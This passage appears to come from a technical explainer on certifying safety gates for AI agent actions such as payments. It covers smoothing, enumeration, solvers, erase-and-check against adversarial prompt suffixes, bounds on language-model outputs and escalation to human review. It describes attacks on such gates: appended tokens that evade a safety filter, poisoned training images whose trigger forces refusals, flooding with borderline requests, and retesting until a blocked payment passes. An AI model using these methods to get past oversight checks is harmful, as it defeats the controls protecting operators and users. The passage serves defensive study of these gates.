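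Sampling the labels can weaken the guarantee even when the list of labels is short. Suppose a record has nine possible labels, half the time the noise replaces the label with a random one, and 99.5 per cent of the noisy copies pass. With ε = σ and one wrong label, the hybrid formula gives a worst case of about 0.80. If the program instead lists the nine labels and 99.5 per cent of copies pass in each branch, the worst case is 0.94. Hybrid smoothing needs one batch of samples instead of nine, but here its worst case falls below a pass mark of 0.90.

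Delattre and colleagues tried the method on census records, which mix categories and numbers. They certified over 30 per cent of records at a numerical error of up to 1.9, measured on rescaled data, when no categories were wrong, but none beyond 0.75 when two were wrong.

Another experiment tested a safety filter on pairs of text and image that are harmless separately but harmful together. On average, the hybrid certificate covered an image change of 3.76 along with one added token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers the image alone. It covered 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for text alone. Protecting against both changes therefore reduced coverage only slightly here, although the averages come from 100 examples for which at least one method had produced a useful certificate. Against an attacker who can replace existing tokens, the average fell from 1.02 tokens for text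 alone to 0.33 for the hybrid certificate.

The guarantee is also weaker than a payment gate would need. It only keeps the smoothed probability of "unsafe" above 0.0046 per cent, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. A filter with a threshold this low blocks inputs on very little evidence, so it may block many harmless ones. Each full certificate took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. A quicker version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

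### When each method is worth using

If the safety rule is readable code and the list of labels is short, sampling has no advantage, because the exact test is faster and has no error allowance. If the designer can train the gate, a Lipschitz certificate also avoids sampling. In *CAGE*, Delattre and colleagues recommend also smoothing the labels only when there are too many of them to list and nobody can inspect the gate. Neither condition held in their tests.

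Smoothing with listed labels is useful when the operator can query a model but not inspect it, such as a fraud score from an outside supplier. However, it needs many queries: nine branches with 2,000 copies each make 18,000 per payment, which would take 15 minutes if sent one after another at 50 milliseconds each. The operator would have to send them in large batches or run the model locally.

Plain sampling is enough to estimate how often a gate errs in normal traffic when errors are not very rare, as in the audits described earlier. It works for any kind of gate, as long as the audited cases are a random sample of that traffic.

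## Keeping the number of cases manageable

The branch test runs once per branch, so its cost depends on how many branches the budget creates. Suppose a record has n discrete fields with k admissible values each. To build a branch with exactly j wrong fields, the program picks j of the n fields, in C(n, j) possible ways, and gives each of them one of its k − 1 other values. With at most d wrong fields, the number of branches is

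Σ C(n, j)(k − 1)^j, summed over j from 0 to d.

| Record | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fields with 4 values each | 16 | 106 | 376 | 1,024 |
| 20 fields with 10 values each | 181 | 15,571 | 846,631 | 10²⁰ |

Delattre and colleagues tested smaller records, with 8, 24 and 36 branches for d = 1, 2 and 3 in one setting and 18, 109 and 256 in another. These counts fit the formula for three fields, with 3, 3 and 4 values in the first setting and 4, 8 and 8 in the second. Both lists therefore contain every combination at d = 3, so the experiments provide little evidence about records with twenty fields. Delattre and colleagues put the practical limit at about d = 2.

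How long a list can be depends on the branch test. They measured each test on records with about nine branches. If the time grows in proportion to the number of branches, longer lists would take:

| Branch test | About 9 branches (measured) | 15,571 branches | 846,631 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one threshold | under 1 microsecond | under 2 milliseconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| Lipschitz | 7.8 milliseconds | 13 seconds | 12 minutes |
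| Mixed-integer solver | 1.7 seconds | 50 minutes | nearly 2 days |

A simple written rule can therefore handle lists far beyond d = 2, while a learned gate soon needs a shorter list. Refusals can also be much faster than approvals, because one failed branch is enough to refuse. A program that tests the strictest branches first often stops early, but it must cover the whole list before it can approve an action.

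### Dropping fields and merging values

The program can leave out of the list any field that the safety rule never reads, because changing that field cannot change the verdict. CAGE-Exact already examines the rule's syntax tree, so it could record which fields appear there. The program can also merge values that lead to the same constraints. If four of ten sources share a limit of 0.60, one of them can stand for all four.

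Suppose a rule reads only five of the twenty fields, and the ten values of each fall into three groups:

| List | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 fields, 10 values each | 181 | 15,571 | 846,631 |
| The 5 fields the rule reads | 46 | 856 | 8,146 |
| The same 5 fields, 3 groups of values each | 11 | 51 | 131 |

For a written rule, these reductions cause no extra refusals, because every omitted branch has the same constraints as one that remains.

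A learned gate is harder to simplify because its output may depend on any input it receives, so the designer has to remove fields before training. If a removed field mattered, the gate can no longer respond to it, and the certificate will not show the omission.

Delattre and colleagues tested this with numerical fields, so their results concern fidelity, not the number of branches. In the experiment described earlier, removing the irrelevant inputs restored the gate's agreement with the rule. A gate trained with a penalty for using many inputs kept roughly 8 to 25 of them and agreed with the rule at least 92 per cent of the time, although the training did not specify which five mattered. Adding noise during training, without removing any inputs, raised the 100-input gate's agreement from 74 to only 87 per cent.

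### Enclosing many branches at once

A program can sometimes find the worst branch without visiting the others. Suppose the limit on a risk score starts at 0.80, and each of twenty fields lowers it by an amount that depends on that field's value. For each field, the program works out how much further the limit would fall under the worst admissible value. It then subtracts the d largest of these drops from the current limit. This gives exactly the strictest limit within the budget, because no field affects what another one contributes. With ten values per field, this takes 180 look-ups, even at d = 3, where the full list has 846,631 branches.

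When fields interact, the program can replace each quantity that varies between branches with an interval containing all its values, and test the worst point of those intervals. This is still sound, but it may combine values that never occur together. Suppose a record has the numbers x₁ = x₂ = 0.7, which we take as exact, and the limit is 4:

| Case | Weighted sum | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
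| First label | 4x₁ + x₂ | 3.5 | pass |
| Second label | x₁ + 4x₂ | 3.5 | pass |
| Enclosure, with both weights between 1 and 4 | at most 4x₁ + 4x₂ | 5.6 | fail |

The enclosure fails because it allows both weights to be 4, which happens under neither label.

In 2019, certified defences for text classifiers, such as Huang and colleagues' defence against typing errors, used enclosures. A network represents each word or letter as a list of numbers, so a program can draw a box around all the permitted substitutes and carry it through the layers by bound propagation. Delattre and colleagues compare their procedure with these defences, but their procedure tests each branch separately.

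For a payment gate, a box around the labels would include cases that don't exist. If the network receives 0 for a credit check and 1 for a sanctions screen, the box also contains 0.5. The network was never trained on such an input, so its score there could be anything, and a low score would cause a needless refusal.

### Discarding whole groups

When an enclosure fails, the program can split the group and try again. Splitting the example above leaves two single branches, and both pass. With a longer list, the program discards every group that passes and keeps splitting the rest until no group remains or a single branch fails. Neural-network verifiers use the same branch-and-bound method on ReLU settings instead of labels.

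The saving depends on how close the record's numbers are to the limits. One enclosure may cover the entire list if they are far from every limit, but if they are close to many limits, the program may have to split nearly every group down to single branches. With N branches and groups split in two each time, it then runs up to 2N − 1 tests, almost twice as many as simple enumeration.

### Handing the case split to a solver

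An SMT solver can search the branches without listing them all. For twenty fields of ten values, the formula needs 200 yes-or-no variables, one for each value of each field. Further conditions require that every field has exactly one value, at most d fields differ from the observed record, and the action is unsafe. The formula grows with the number of fields and values, not with the number of branches. When a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, modern solvers derive a new condition that excludes every other branch with the same conflict.

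The drawback is that nobody can reliably predict how long the search will take. A solver may settle one record in milliseconds and time out on a similar one. When it times out, the gate must refuse.

How the designer writes the formula also makes a large difference. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, studied networks that round every intermediate result to a few bits to save computation. The rounding turns each ReLU into a staircase, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, so methods based on linear constraints become very slow. Henzinger and colleagues instead described the calculation to an SMT solver bit by bit, and shortened the formula in three ways:

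- They worked out in advance which variables can take only one value, and fixed them.
- They gave each variable only as many bits as its possible range requires.
- They removed calculations that the formula repeated at the level of single bits.

On two standard robustness benchmarks, these changes together made verification up to a thousand times faster than existing tools.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard, whereas verifying networks that use exact real numbers is NP-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe, but have not proved, that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

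The proof turns logical puzzles of the form "is there an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ …" into networks. If "for every" precedes k of the variables, these networks use numbers 2^k bits long. A network in a phone or a car typically uses 8-bit numbers. With so few bits, a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore doesn't show that 8-bit networks are harder to verify than ordinary ones, although the tools available in 2020 could handle only much smaller 8-bit networks.

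### Making the numbers finite as well

Rounding only the input, by contrast, can make verification easy. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) put a rounding step q in front of a trained network f, so the combined program computes f(q(x)). This step, called *input quantisation*, moves each input to the nearest point on a fixed grid. All inputs that round to the same grid point form a *cell* and produce the same output. There are finitely many cells, so a program can run the network once for each and check every output.

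They tested this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system mentioned earlier, in its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had calculated how good each possible manoeuvre would be in millions of situations, but the resulting table took up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight systems. A set of 45 small networks approximates it in 2.4 megabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Jia and Rinard used the grid of the table itself, which has

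32 distances × 41 directions × 41 headings × 4 × 4 speeds = 860,672 cells.

They couldn't obtain the original training data, so they trained two networks of their own. These recommended the same manoeuvre as the table in 96.9 and 98.5 per cent of the cells.

Jia and Rinard then checked one safety property, chosen because it usually takes verifiers the longest. It requires the network to advise a strong left turn when another aircraft is close by in a certain position, even if the previous advice was a weak right turn. They compared their method with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations:

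| Method | Small network (5 layers of 50 units) | Large network (7 layers of 100 units) |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| The 60 cells for this property, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 cells, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

For this property, enumeration was about 86,000 times faster on the large network and about 300 times faster on the small one. Running every cell also provides the outputs needed to check any other property on the same grid. Each network covers one of five previous pieces of advice and one of seven values for the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Covering the full table would therefore require 35 networks and about 30 million cells, which would take roughly half a minute at the large network's speed.

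Three details weaken the comparison. ReluVal's proof covers the network without rounding, while enumeration covers only the version with rounding, so the aircraft must use that version. Jia and Rinard report how long the check took but not whether the property held. In one place, they also give the required advice as "weak right".

Third, the count of 60 seems to leave out some cells. The property covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid points are about 0.157 apart. A direction of −0.4 rounds to the grid point at −0.471, which lies outside that range but still determines the network's output. The count of 60 matches using only the two grid points inside the range, and including the third should give 90. Checking the extra cells would take little more time, but a proof by cases is invalid if it omits any case.

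Enumeration also avoids the rounding differences that may arise between other verifiers and the deployed network. If the operator runs the cells on the same software and hardware as the final system, the check covers the outputs that system will produce.

A payment gate could round risk scores to the nearest 0.01. The range from 0.36 to 0.56 then contains 21 possible scores, so two labels need 42 runs. But five numbers with 21 values each give more than four million combinations per label, so the method suits only records with a few numbers. Rounding can also hide a violation. A score of 0.524 rounds to 0.52 and appears to meet the sanctions screen limit. To prevent this, the gate would have to round scores up or lower the limit by 0.005.

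### Undoing every possible addition to a prompt

The number of cases also depends on whether the program lists the attacker's possible additions or the possible original prompts. Suppose someone adds up to three tokens to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. The attacker has trillions of endings to choose from, as calculated earlier, but a filter given the altered prompt needs to check only four possible originals: the whole prompt, and the prompt without its last one, two or three tokens.

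*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) uses this idea in a method called *erase-and-check*. It works as follows:

1. Run the safety filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and run the filter on each shortened version.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If the attacker added i tokens, with i no greater than d, erasing the last i tokens restores the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check refuses the altered prompt too. The share of harmful prompts that the filter flags without an attack is therefore a lower bound on the share that erase-and-check refuses under attack. If the filter flags 90 of 100 harmful requests, erase-and-check refuses at least 90 of them, whichever tokens the attacker adds to the end, up to d.

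An attacker who can add tokens elsewhere creates many more cases. For a received prompt of n tokens, the largest number of versions to check is:

| Where the attacker adds up to d tokens | Versions to check | n = 100, d = 3 | n = 100, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + dn − d(d − 1)/2 | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Σ C(n, j), for j from 0 to d | 166,751 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

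The first two lists are short enough for a fast filter. The third quickly becomes impractical, even though the size of the vocabulary no longer matters.

Erase-and-check guarantees refusals, whereas the payment gate guarantees that approved actions are safe. Erase-and-check therefore errs mainly by refusing harmless prompts. Each shortened version of a prompt gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless, but the filter might flag "How do I kill a". The guarantee also does not cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise in their original form.

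### Bounds when the list cannot be finished

Even for a single prompt, a language model has too many possible answers to list. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* computes lower and upper bounds on the total probability of all answers that satisfy a given rule, without listing them all.

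The method discards groups of answers that share a *prefix*, meaning that they begin with the same tokens. This requires a *prefix-closed* rule, which an answer cannot go back to satisfying once it has broken it. "Never use the delete command" is prefix-closed, but "End with a full stop" isn't, because an unfinished sentence breaks it until the last token.

BEAVER builds a tree of prefixes as follows:

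1. Select the most probable unfinished prefix.
2. Run the model once to obtain the probability of every possible next token.
3. Discard each continuation that breaks the rule, and add the others to the tree.
4. Update the two bounds and repeat.

The lower bound is the total probability of the finished answers that satisfy the rule. The upper bound adds the probability of all the unfinished prefixes, as if every continuation would satisfy the rule. The true probability lies between the two, so the user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

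The paper illustrates this with a toy model that writes computer commands from a vocabulary of 16 tokens, one of which marks the end. The user asks for a list of files, and the rule forbids deleting files, changing permissions or reading the password file. An answer has at most five tokens, including the end marker. Rejecting the delete command as a first token eliminates 3,616 possible answers. The bounds are 0.01 and 0.90 after one run of the model, and 0.70 and 0.80 after ten. A comparison method draws ten complete answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. It needs 34 runs but finds only four distinct answers, which gives bounds of 0.448 and 0.93.

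The main experiments used four open models with vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens. Each method could run the model up to 100 times per prompt. The first task had 100 mathematical problems. The second tested whether the models revealed real email addresses, and the third whether they wrote insecure code after a prompt that encouraged it. For the last two tasks, the researchers counted the prompts for which the bounds proved that the model would break the rule more than 10 per cent of the time.

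| Model | Correct maths answers: sampling | Correct maths answers: BEAVER | Risky email prompts, of 100: sampling / BEAVER | Risky code prompts, of 204: sampling / BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 34.1–43.3% | 34.3–35.6% | 15 / 67 | 9 / 68 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 35.6–70.4% | 39.5–43.9% | 20 / 68 | 1 / 53 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 38.4–54.1% | 40.4–42.6% | 16 / 66 | 2 / 86 |
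| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 43.0–55.2% | 43.5–45.4% | 18 / 69 | 0 / 50 |

BEAVER's bounds were much tighter than the comparison method's, but that method was a weak baseline because it ignores how often an answer appears, which ordinary sampling uses. An estimate from ordinary sampling would come with a confidence level, so it could not provide the same deterministic guarantee. It might still give a useful figure for less effort, but the paper doesn't test this.

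The choice of which prefix to expand next had a smaller effect than the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. On the maths task with the smallest model, always expanding the most probable prefix left a gap of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for picking prefixes at random in proportion to their probability. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.33 shrank the gap to 0.1 points, because a few answers then had more of the probability and BEAVER reached them early. The lower temperature also raised the number of risky code prompts that BEAVER identified for this model from 68 to 110. The bounds therefore apply only to the temperature at which the researchers computed them.

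BEAVER also needs the model's exact probabilities for every possible next token, which many commercial services do not provide. It examines one prompt at a time and may have to test the rule on 150,000 continuations after each run. This testing is quick for a list of forbidden words, but slow if every test calls another program.

BEAVER can stop early because the model's own probabilities limit how much the unexplored answers could contribute. A payment gate has to refuse if its list is unfinished, because the budget (d, ε) assigns no probabilities to the branches and any untested branch could contain the true record.

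## How much a sound gate must refuse

Any gate that checks a whole neighbourhood will refuse some actions that would have been safe. A better design can remove the refusals caused by a loose test or a poorly trained gate, but no sound gate can avoid those that follow from the budget.

### The unavoidable refusals

The distance m from the observed numbers to the nearest unsafe point in any branch, which appeared in the Lipschitz test, is called the *worst-branch margin*:

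m(z, a) = min over s′ of inf{‖x′ − x‖ : Safe((s′, x′), a) = 0}.

The infimum, inf, is the largest distance such that no unsafe point is closer. The formula uses it because there may be no nearest unsafe point. For the payment with a score of 0.46, the credit check limit is 0.14 away and the sanctions screen limit is 0.06 away, so m = 0.06.

Delattre and colleagues prove that every sound gate must refuse when m is below ε:

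1. If m < ε, some branch s′ contains unsafe numbers x′ less than ε away from x.
2. The record (s′, x′) is in the neighbourhood, because s′ is on the list and x′ is within ε.
3. A sound gate allows an action only if it is safe for every record in the neighbourhood, so it must refuse this one.

The proof doesn't depend on how the gate reaches its decision, so it applies to a written rule, a neural network, a language model of any size, or a person who promises never to approve an action that might be unsafe within the budget. It also applies to every joint-gap witness.

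When m equals ε exactly, whether a gate must refuse depends on whether the limit itself counts as safe. The payment rule accepts a sanctions score of 0.52, so a gate may allow an observed score of 0.42. If the rule required a score strictly below 0.52, the gate would have to refuse. Only 7 of 885,809 checks on card records fell exactly on that line, so the distinction hardly matters in practice.

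No sound gate can therefore cover more than the share of decisions with m ≥ ε, and the exact test covers all of that share. To approve the payment at 0.46 soundly, the operator has to shrink the neighbourhood. Confirming that the score came from a credit check would raise m to 0.14, and a fresh score accurate to within 0.05 would lower ε below the margin.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) has a similar result for classifiers. If no two inputs within ε of each other may receive different classes, the classifier must abstain on a strip at least ε wide between the classes. It can put ε/2 of the strip on each side of the boundary. A payment gate needs the full ε on the safe side, because only its approvals carry a guarantee.

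### The avoidable refusals

If m is above ε and the gate still refuses, the cause is the test or the gate. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that, because of such refusals, the share of inputs a verifier certifies is only a lower bound on the share that is truly robust.

Training can matter even more. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) used three methods to train networks of the same design to recognise handwritten digits, then ran the same certifier on all of them. Here ε is the largest change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

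| Training method | Certified, ε = 0.01 | Certified, ε = 0.03 | Certified, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.2% | 51.9% | 3.5% |
| On deliberately altered images | 97.8% | 70.4% | 10.9% |
| To satisfy the certifier's bounds | 98.3% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

All three methods averaged between 98.3 and 98.8 per cent accuracy, so an operator could not have told from accuracy alone that one gate would refuse almost everything. But the certifier was incomplete, so the experiment does not show how many of the refused images could actually have been affected by small changes.

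Delattre and colleagues could separate the causes because they knew the true rule. The smoothed gate allowed provably safe decisions with an average margin of 0.378 and refused others with an average margin of 0.189. Both averages are well above ε = 0.10, so an exact test would have allowed the refused decisions too. Most of the Lipschitz gate's loss came from scores that understated the distance to danger.

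### Coverage on natural traffic

Earlier sections mostly gave the share of *provably safe* decisions that a gate allows. An operator also needs the share of *all* decisions, which is the first figure multiplied by the proportion of decisions that are provably safe. Delattre and colleagues report it for records in their natural proportions, with ε = 0.10:

| Setting | Test | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
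| Card transactions | exact | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Server telemetry | exact | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Simulated records, with verdicts from Open Policy Agent | Lipschitz | 12.3–13.6% | 86.4–87.7% |
| Payment and money-laundering thresholds | smoothing | 2.0–9.2% | 90.8–98.0% |

The refusals include actions that were unsafe as observed, which any accurate gate would refuse.

The table can't be used to rank the tests, because each row uses different records and rules. In the last setting, smoothing allowed 20 to 34 per cent of provably safe decisions. If the low figures go together, and so do the high ones, only about 10 to 27 per cent of all decisions there were provably safe, and even the exact test would have refused at least 73 per cent. The same calculation for the simulated records suggests that between a third and a half of decisions were provably safe.

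A fairer comparison keeps the task the same. In one set of simulated tasks, the tests allowed these shares of provably safe decisions:

| Test | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% |
| Lipschitz | 41–54% | 27–37% |
| Smoothing, 10,000 samples | 43–52% | 23–32% |
| Smoothing, 2,000 samples | 40–47% | 13–19% |

The exact test ranks first by definition. The order of the others is less certain, because the Lipschitz test and smoothing used different networks. In a separate finance experiment, smoothing with 2,000 samples allowed 50 per cent of provably safe decisions, while the Lipschitz test allowed 26 per cent.

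Most refused requests may also be harmless. In a natural sample of 10,000 card transactions, the smoothed gate allowed no fraud, but only 3.3 per cent of the transactions it refused were fraudulent. It therefore refused about 29 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one. These figures imply that it allowed only about 15 per cent of the sample.

### What a larger budget costs

The margin is a minimum over branches, so adding a branch can lower it but never raise it. In the experiment described earlier, adding eight superfluous branches cut the share of provably safe decisions allowed from 17.2 to 0.2 per cent. On average, each extra branch removed between a third and a half of the remaining approvals. Delattre and colleagues do not name the test they used, but it cannot have been the exact one, which would have allowed 100 per cent of these decisions before any branches were added.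 They call the added branches "inert". If the branches had no effect on the rule, the exact test would have lost no approvals, so the loss probably came from a learned gate giving low scores to unfamiliar labels.

Longer lists do not always reduce the share allowed by this much. In the setting where the list grew from 8 branches to 36, the share that the Lipschitz gate allowed fell only from 59 to 45 per cent. The size of the drop depends on whether a new branch is stricter than those already on the list, or whether the gate scores it badly.

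The payment passes if its score is at most 0.52 − ε, so the cut-off is 0.42 for ε = 0.10 and 0.32 for ε = 0.20. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each 0.01 increase in ε would reduce coverage by one percentage point. The reduction would be larger if many scores lay just below the cut-off.

On the French housing rule, the exact test allowed 34 per cent of cases at ε = 0.03 and 22 per cent at ε = 0.10. These must be shares of all cases, not of provably safe cases as Delattre and colleagues label them, because the exact test allows every provably safe case.

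An operator may therefore be tempted to declare a smaller budget than the evidence supports. This would improve coverage, but the certificate would not account for some real errors.

### Flooding the gate with borderline requests

An attacker can exploit the unavoidable refusals to disrupt the system by sending many requests with small margins. If the risk score depends partly on the amount, for example, the attacker can try different amounts until genuine scores fall between 0.42 and 0.52, without falsifying anything. These borderline payments look acceptable and may need a person's attention, whereas the operator can reject a plainly unsafe payment outright.

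Delattre and colleagues simulated this attack on the exact test with card data. They increased the strength of the attack in four steps:

| Attack strength | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 41% | 55% | 70% | 84% | 99% |

The gate produced no false allows at any attack strength. Its refusal rate rises linearly with attack strength, as it would if the attacker replaced that share of normal traffic with requests the gate almost always refuses. The starting rate of 41 per cent may overstate refusals for ordinary traffic, because the sample contained extra borderline records.

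They tried two remedies. One, a limit on the number of requests from each source, kept refusals to 37 per cent and discarded 84 per cent of the attacker's requests. The refusal rate was lower than without an attack, probably because the discarded requests did not count as refusals. The limit could block honest customers who share a source, and an attacker with many accounts could get around it.

The other remedy was to reduce ε to 0.02 during the attack. Refusals fell from 99 to 75 per cent, but Delattre and colleagues report a "residual exposure" of 24 per cent, equal to the share of requests that the gate newly allowed. The theorem predicts this, because the exact test makes no avoidable refusals and every additional approval is therefore unsafe somewhere in the original neighbourhood. Delattre and colleagues still count no false allows because they use the smaller budget to define them.

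A learned gate can also be attacked through its training data. Lorenz and colleagues added images equal to 1 per cent of the training set, each with a small white square in one corner and a random label, so the network learned no stable answer for images with the square. With ordinary training and ε = 0.02, the certifier still passed 86.6 per cent of normal images, but only 15.6 per cent of images with the square. An attacker could therefore leave the gate working normally during testing and trigger refusals later.

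They tested three existing defences against these hidden triggers. Two failed to detect the attack. The third, which removes rarely used parts of the network, raised the certified share of triggered images to at most 38 per cent. A written rule has no training data to poison, but borderline requests can still flood it.

Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost of a decision as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

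where a is the share of refusals. If handling a refusal takes one minute, raising a from 41 to 99 per cent increases the average from about 25 seconds per request to 59. They conclude that whatever handles the refusals must be able to carry the full load of the system, not just the occasional difficult case.

### Refusing because of low confidence

Most research on systems that decline to answer uses confidence instead of proof. Under Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) summarises, a classifier gives its most probable answer only if its confidence is high enough to justify the risk of a mistake. If a wrong approval costs 500 euros and a review costs 5, the system should approve a payment when the chance of a mistake is below 1 per cent.

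This approach, called *selective prediction*, has two measures. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system accepts, and *risk* is its average loss on those cases, often the error rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the relationship between them the risk-coverage trade-off. A stricter confidence threshold usually lowers both. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a well-known result in which an image classifier accepted 60 per cent of images and, for 2 per cent of those, left the right label out of its top five guesses.

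The two approaches can lead to different decisions on the payment at 0.46. Suppose one label in 1,000 is stale, and the true score is above 0.52 in a tenth of those cases. The chance of a wrong approval is then one in 10,000, and the expected loss is 0.05 euros, while a review costs 5 euros. Chow's rule approves the payment, but a sound gate has to refuse it. Confidence is the better basis for the decision if the errors are random, their probabilities are known, and the operator can absorb an occasional loss.

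The calculation fails if the errors are not random. A stale cache may repeat the same error, and an attacker may look for records where the system is confident and wrong. The average risk can be low even in these cases. Confidence scores can also be poor. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) attributes the gap between real systems and ideal ones partly to scores that rank cases badly and to data that change after training. A proof is worth its extra refusals when a single error would do great harm, or when nobody can estimate how likely the errors are.

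Delattre and colleagues compared a certified gate with an ordinary one at equal coverage. They used 3,000 card transactions, 68 of them fraudulent, and altered the frauds within the budget:

| Gate | Transactions allowed | Altered frauds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 37% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary, limited to the same volume | 37% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 92.7% |

They describe the last column as the share of fraud among the allowed transactions, but 53.2 per cent of some 1,100 transactions would be far more than 68 frauds. Read as shares of the 68 frauds, the figures come to about 3, 36 and 63. The result suggests that refusing more often does not replace checking the neighbourhood. But the test used the kind of attack that the certificate addresses, and an ordinary gate might do much better on unaltered transactions.

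*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes *perfect* selective classification, a stricter form of selective prediction in which the system may answer only when it is certain to be right. The system keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and answers only if they all give the same answer. This is closer to the payment gate, which acts only if every possible record leads to the same verdict.

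The two differ in how they can reduce refusals. New training examples rule out candidate rules, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) notes that coverage can approach 100 per cent as the data grow, if the labels contain no errors and the number of candidate rules is finite. But training examples don't show whether today's label is stale or today's score is off by 0.10. Even a payment gate that has learned the rule perfectly must refuse the payment at 0.46 until someone confirms the label or obtains a more accurate score.

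## Where refused cases go

When a certificate fails, the gate blocks the proposed action, but the system still has to do something with the request. It has four options:

- It can refuse and close the request.
- It can gather better information and test the action again.
- It can *escalate*, which means suspending the action until a person or another authority decides.
- It can take a *fallback action*, which its designers have judged safe in advance.

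Delattre and colleagues send refused actions to human review. This works for a payment that can wait until the afternoon, but not for a robot that is about to hit a wall. It also takes up reviewers' time with cases that a database lookup could settle.

### Choosing an outcome

The right choice depends on whether doing nothing is safe, how much time is left, and whether anyone could undo the action. A system can work through these steps in order:

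1. If it is unsafe to do nothing while the decision is pending, take the fallback action now, then continue.
2. If the action is unsafe for every record in the neighbourhood, refuse. No further detail within the budget can change that.
3. If the program can obtain a fact in time that might change the verdict, obtain it and test again.
4. If a person can decide in time, escalate. When nobody could undo the action, require the reviewer to establish the missing fact. When someone could, the operator may accept the reviewer's judgement.
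5. Otherwise, refuse.

For the payment at 0.46, holding the money is safe, so step 1 does not apply. Step 2 would close the request only if the score were above 0.70, because then even the lowest possible score would break the looser limit of 0.60. At step 3, the program looks up which tool produced the score. If the tool's log shows a credit check, the payment passes. If the log is inconclusive, the system holds the payment and asks a person. A card payment in a shop leaves only a few seconds to decide, so the system would decline it without asking a person.

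A robot rolling towards a doorway at one metre per second is different, because refusing its next command does not stop it. If a person needed a minute to respond, the robot would travel 60 metres in that time, so it has to brake first. Once it has stopped, doing nothing is safe, and it can take another look or call for help much as the payment system does.

Repeated testing can pass a payment that should be refused. Suppose the score really does come from a sanctions screen and its true value is 0.53, just above the limit of 0.52. The payment passes only if a reading is 0.42 or lower, an error of at least 0.11, which is outside the budget of 0.10. If one reading in forty is that low, a program that retests until the payment passes has a 22 per cent chance of success within ten independent readings. The operator should therefore fix the number of retests in advance. A second query about the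 label must also bypass the cache, which may have supplied a stale label the first time.

### What it means to hold a request

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives escalation a formal definition. Let s be the state of the system, such as account balances and permissions, and let P be the list of requests awaiting a decision. T(s, a) is the state after action a. The three possible decisions then have these effects:

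- Allow: (s, P) becomes (T(s, a), P).
- Refuse: (s, P) stays as it is.
- Escalate: (s, P) becomes (s, P ∪ {(s, a)}).

Escalation adds the request to the list and changes nothing else, so no money moves until somebody answers. Fernandez reserves "refuse" for actions that break the rule and "escalate" for those whose status is unclear. Most failed certificates leave it unclear whether the action is safe, so in his terms those actions should be escalated.

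If the reviewer approves, the action runs in the current state, which may differ from the one the gate checked. Suppose an account holds 1,000 euros and the gate refers a payment of 900 euros to the reviewer at ten o'clock. At eleven, another payment takes 300 euros. At noon, the reviewer approves the first payment, looking at a screen that still shows 1,000. The system must check the balance again before it pays.

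A second check is not enough if it is a separate step, because another payment could leave between the check and the transfer. Fernandez proves this by constructing a sequence in which a check allows an action, something outside changes the state, and the action then runs. Approval after escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the final check and the action form one indivisible step. A database transaction or a lock around both can achieve this. The theorem assumes that something else can change the state between the check and the action, so it does not apply to a system that handles one request at a time.

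The system could also lock the account from the first test until the reviewer answers, but that might freeze it for hours. It is more practical to release the account, then check and pay in a single transaction once the approval arrives.

Fernandez classifies common policy engines, including Open Policy Agent and Cedar, as having this gap because they return a decision and leave another program to act on it. Kubernetes closes the gap for a single object but not for quotas that several objects share. He classifies only his own protocol as closing it fully.

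For a payment gate there is a further difficulty. If the program simply repeats the certificate when the approval arrives, the payment at 0.46 fails again. What the program should do depends on what the reviewer has contributed:

- If the reviewer has established that the score came from a credit check, the program removes the sanctions branch and runs the certificate again. It passes, and the proof is as good as the reviewer's fact.
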